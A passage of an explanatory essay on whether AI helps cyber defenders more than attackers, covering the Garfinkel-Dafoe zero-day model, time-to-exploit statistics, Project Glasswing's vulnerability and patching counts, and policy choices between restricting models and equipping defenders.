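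Democracies also have most of the world's leading security companies. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and CrowdStrike published details of AI-run attacks in 2026, which let other possible victims look for the same signs. China has large security companies too, but it requires them to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours, which may help its spies as much as its defenders. American defences are weaker than they could be, partly by choice. By December, CISA had gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader, and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, called on the administration to rebuild it.

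The claim that democracies are more exposed is convincing for elections and for leaks meant to influence voters. It is much less convincing for ordinary break-ins, because the public record is better evidence of which governments disclose attacks than of whose networks are easiest to enter.

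## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

The agencies' fourth premise is that defenders repair flaws too slowly to keep attackers from using them. AI may eventually leave well-maintained software with very few flaws to find. So far, though, it has found flaws much faster than people can fix them, which helps attackers against any organisation that is slow to patch.

### The defenders' advantages

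A software maker can search its code for flaws before anyone else sees it. If the maker of the gateway with the 64-character limit had run an AI model over the login code before release, it could have added the missing length check before any attacker had a gateway to study. Makers also have the source code, which attackers often lack, and know what the code is supposed to do. Aspen Digital adds that defenders have legitimate access to their own systems and far more people than attackers do.

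One patch protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker usually has to break into each organisation separately. Repairs also last, so each one leaves one fewer old flaw to find. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from the team that handles cyber incidents for EU institutions, attributes the current surge in discoveries of old flaws to decades of underinvestment in security. On this view, the surge is painful but temporary, because the stock of old flaws shrinks as they are repaired.

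The web browser Firefox is the best example so far of AI helping defenders. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 more while testing Mythos Preview. An attacker with the same model would now have to look for flaws that it missed.

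### A model in which attackers gain first

Attackers can search for flaws too, so it isn't obvious who gains when both sides get better at it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, answer this with a simple model. Suppose a program contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker as a zero-day only if the defender has missed it. If both sides search at random, the expected number of zero-days is

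Z = A × (N − D) / N

This is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share that the defender missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws found by each side | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of software flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both sides gives attackers more zero-days. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, defenders have usually found the attackers' flaws too, and more searching by both sides helps defenders.

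Garfinkel and Dafoe make the simplifying assumptions that each side finds flaws independently of the other, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none remain. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic about defenders' prospects today. If both sides use the same AI model, they are likely to find many of the same flaws, which leaves fewer zero-days. Assuming a constant rate of discovery is too simple because the last flaws are usually the hardest to find. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that reasonable changes to their assumptions don't alter the basic pattern.

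The second assumption matters more in the long run. Developers constantly add code, and AI now writes much of it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* cites experts who warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of the code it produces. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if they can find most of the flaws in their software faster than new ones appear.

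The model also treats finding a flaw as equivalent to fixing it. If both sides find all ten flaws, the formula leaves the attacker with none to use, but if the defender has fixed only four by then, the attacker can still use the other six. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that the result assumes companies will invest in defence. If a defender spends nothing, an attacker gains by spending more.

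Real software is hard to place in this table. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as with the previous model, so Firefox was probably far from the bottom row in early 2026. The same model found a single minor vulnerability in the data-transfer program curl, which may be close to the bottom row. Most software has had much less scrutiny than either program.

### The attackers' advantages

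An attacker needs only one usable flaw and can ignore the rest. CERT-EU points out that defenders also have to check that each reported flaw is real, fix it properly and make sure the fix doesn't break anything else, while an attacker whose exploit fails can just try another.

Patches also help attackers, because they show where the flaw was. AI can now turn them into exploits cheaply, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox patches. CERT-EU puts the usual patching cycle in large organisations at 30 to 60 days, so attackers often have weeks to exploit a flaw before the patch is installed.

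Some equipment never gets the patch, which may be because its maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting it, or because its owner does not know it is there. Kutscher notes that network gateways and similar devices tend to run for long periods without a restart and are often left out of patching programmes. Attackers can keep exploiting the same old flaw in them.

One flaw may be enough for an intruder to get in, but they then have to get through several more stages unnoticed, while the defender needs only one good alert. In 2025, organisations themselves discovered 52% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated, up from 43% the year before. Defenders can therefore do quite well with imperfect software if somebody monitors the network.

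### What "minus seven days" means

Whether a slow patch does any harm depends on when attackers start using the flaw. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a patch. If attackers first exploit the flaw 60 days after the patch comes out, the company was never exposed to an attack. If they start seven days before the patch comes out, it is exposed for those 7 days plus the 30 it takes to install the patch, or 37 in all. The last column of this table shows the same cases for a company that installs patches in three days:

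| First exploitation | Days exposed, patch installed after 30 days | Days exposed, patch installed after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days after the patch | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days after | 25 | 0 |
| 7 days before | 37 | 10 |

Fast patching eliminates the exposure in the second case and greatly reduces it in the third. But in the third case, systems are still exposed for the first seven days because there is no patch to install.

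Google estimated in *M-Trends 2026* that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025, down from minus one in 2024 and 63 days in 2018. A negative number means that, on average, exploitation began before the patch was available.

The estimate covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are a small minority. In its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), the security company Rapid7 counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, about 0.8% of those disclosed. Attackers apparently never exploit the typical flaw, so the estimate that exploitation begins a week before the patch does not apply to it.

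A mean can hide wide variation. If attackers first exploited nine flaws 3 days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though a company that patched within two days would have closed nine of the ten before attackers used them. The real pattern in 2023 was less encouraging. Of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied, attackers had used 97 before a patch existed, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. They were most likely to first exploit the other 41 within a month of the patch.

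However, time to exploit measures only how soon the first attack comes, and most victims may be attacked later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before the patch in July 2025 and three more began exploiting afterwards. Prompt patching came too late to stop the first two groups but gave organisations a good chance of stopping the other three.

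The estimate shows that defenders had little time to spare even before attackers had good AI. CERT-EU uses it as evidence that AI tools have broken the traditional patching cycle, but it can't support that claim because it covers 2025, before models like Mythos Preview existed, and the time to exploit had already been falling for years. Kutscher also writes that Google does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

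### What defenders have achieved with AI

The US military agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair software flaws without human help. CERT-EU reports that the systems found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code in four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA had planted these flaws, and the systems repaired 43. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but the systems also found 18 that nobody had planted. The repairs may matter more than the discoveries, because writing repairs is a large part of the work that now delays defenders.

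Project Glasswing is much bigger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations also got access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June. By 22 May, Anthropic and its first partners had counted more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before.

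These are mostly the participants' own counts, but reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, have checked some of the results from Anthropic's separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic reports that the model rated 6,202 suspected flaws there as high or critical. The reviewers had examined 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (91%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62%) to be high or critical. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are that serious.

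AI can also help with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as the absence of a whole class of flaw. A proof can cover every possible user name on the gateway, whereas a tester can try only some, such as names of 10, 64 and 80 characters. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

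In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the ready-made components developers use to build programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because a small, separately verified program checks each proof. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that such a checker rejects any invalid proof, so an AI model that makes things up has to try again.

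In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a proof takes the defender straight to the bottom row for one type of flaw, without anyone finding the flaws one by one. But a proof of this kind covers only the property somebody chose to prove, under stated conditions, so it doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, but only if they are single-threaded and their inputs don't exceed a set size.

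### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Most of the flaws that Glasswing has found in open-source software are still there, as far as Anthropic knows. Its public count covers flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, and the November ones from Anthropic (2026):

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
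| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported vulnerabilities with patches doubled in five months, but the number without patches tripled. Anthropic reported about 3,500 more vulnerabilities in that time, while maintainers patched about 530.

The true backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. At the maintainers' request, Anthropic also sent 1,129 of its early reports without checking them, and some of those will have been wrong or trivial. Still, the backlog would have kept growing even if maintainers had patched three times as many flaws.

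Volunteers maintain much open-source software in their spare time. Anthropic says several maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. Companies that repair their own code can patch it much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the companies also had paid staff and didn't need to persuade outsiders to do the work.

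Lower-quality reports than Anthropic's have also added to maintainers' workload. Many projects have bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. According to CERT-EU, curl closed its programme in January 2026, and HackerOne, the largest bounty platform, stopped taking submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty in April. AI had made reports so easy to write that the people reviewing them couldn't keep up. Some reports were worthless and others described real flaws, but a maintainer has to investigate each one to find out which.

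AI can also do part of the repair work. CERT-EU built a system that finds a flaw, writes a patch and submits it for approval, and Google DeepMind's CodeMender agent has contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. But AI-written patches can introduce new mistakes, so a person still has to review them. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the new version itself.

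### Patches that break things

Installing patches quickly is risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Companies normally test updates on a few machines first to avoid such failures, and testing takes time.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. However, the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to an urgent effort to patch flaws that AI had found.

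The official explanation covers only one of several outages, and outsiders can't check it. Microsoft said that its outage had nothing to do with AI. Still, the explanation is plausible, because more patches mean more chances for something to go wrong. If an organisation installs 200 patches a month and 1% of them break something, it has two failures a month. If the number of patches rises fivefold, as it did in one release from Palo Alto Networks, and the failure rate stays the same, it will have ten. It will have more if it also skips some of its testing to save time.

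Defenders therefore have to choose which patches to rush. A CISA directive tells US federal agencies to consider whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, how easily they could automate the attack and how much damage it would do. Since attackers used fewer than 1% of serious new flaws in 2025, most patches could safely have waited for testing. This approach will work less well if AI makes exploits so easy to develop that attackers use many more flaws. Rapid7's figure for the share of flaws used was still very low in 2025, but it was up from under 0.1% three years earlier.

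### Who gets the protection?

A large bank can give an AI model to engineers who know its systems, while a small water utility may have one person who looks after the computers among other duties. The utility benefits from Glasswing indirectly, because Microsoft's patches reach its office computers through automatic updates. It benefits much less on equipment that doesn't update automatically, and not at all where the supplier never writes a patch.

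AI can make an organisation that patches slowly less safe even if its own security stays the same. Suppose attackers used to need 40 days to turn a patch into an exploit, and a bank and a utility both installed patches within 30 days, so neither was exposed to these exploits. AI then cuts the attackers' time to 5 days and the bank's to 3, while the utility still takes 30. The bank still patches in time, but the utility is now exposed for 25 days per patch. If attackers find the bank too hard, they may also spend more time on targets like the utility.

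Hospitals are in a similar position. They can't easily switch off a scanner or a laboratory system to update it, and they often need the manufacturer's approval to change a medical device. Local governments run many separate services on small budgets. Outside companies that filter internet traffic can give these organisations some help. CERT-EU notes that they can block known attacks within hours, which protects a customer until it installs the patch. But the service costs money, and it doesn't cover a controller that a contractor has connected through a separate modem.

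Large organisations get hacked too, as American agencies and the European Commission were in the autumn. Money and staff let an organisation patch quickly, but a big network also has more systems that people have forgotten about. In 2025 the NCSC predicted a gap between organisations that keep up and those that don't. That gap probably exists within many large organisations as well as between large and small ones.

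### Restricting models or equipping defenders

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance (2025)* argues that asking how to help defenders is more useful than asking which side is ahead, since governments would want to help defenders either way. Governments can try to keep capable models away from attackers or give more defenders access to these models.

Aspen Digital expects open-weight models to undermine restrictions, and it criticises the US government for concentrating on such restrictions. It wants CISA to publish a catalogue of AI security tools and to deliver the tools through groups that small organisations already trust, such as university cybersecurity clinics. It warns that tools without training would produce "noise without signal", because many defenders have no experience of judging whether a reported flaw is real.

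CSIS, the Washington think tank, also focuses mainly on equipping defenders. It wants Congress to fund repairs in open-source software, small businesses and local utilities. But it supports some control over models too, including the voluntary 30-day government review before release that President Trump's order of June 2026 set up. It expects a period of severe vulnerability before AI defences are widely in place, and notes that the best results so far come from pilots and controlled tests.

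The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a tool that helps defenders detect vulnerabilities may also help attackers exploit them. This is a good reason to be careful with the strongest models while nothing similar is freely available, but a weaker reason to deny a hospital a tool that attackers can already download.

Anthropic's current policy combines the two approaches. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, and those who qualify have fewer requests blocked. This keeps some control over who uses the models, but it suits organisations with security professionals who can apply. A town without such staff would have to rely on a contractor or a government service.

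The case for equipping defenders seems stronger, mainly because restrictions only delay attackers, and defenders have to use that time to fix flaws. If more than 4,000 reported flaws are still open when attackers get an equally good model, the delay will have achieved much less than it could have. But giving out more AI models won't by itself remove the bottleneck, which is now mostly a shortage of people to check, test and install fixes. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free model use and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The free use can also help with repairs, because maintainers can use the models to write patches as well as find flaws. Still, a maintainer who has asked for fewer reports would probably benefit more from a paid colleague than from another scan.
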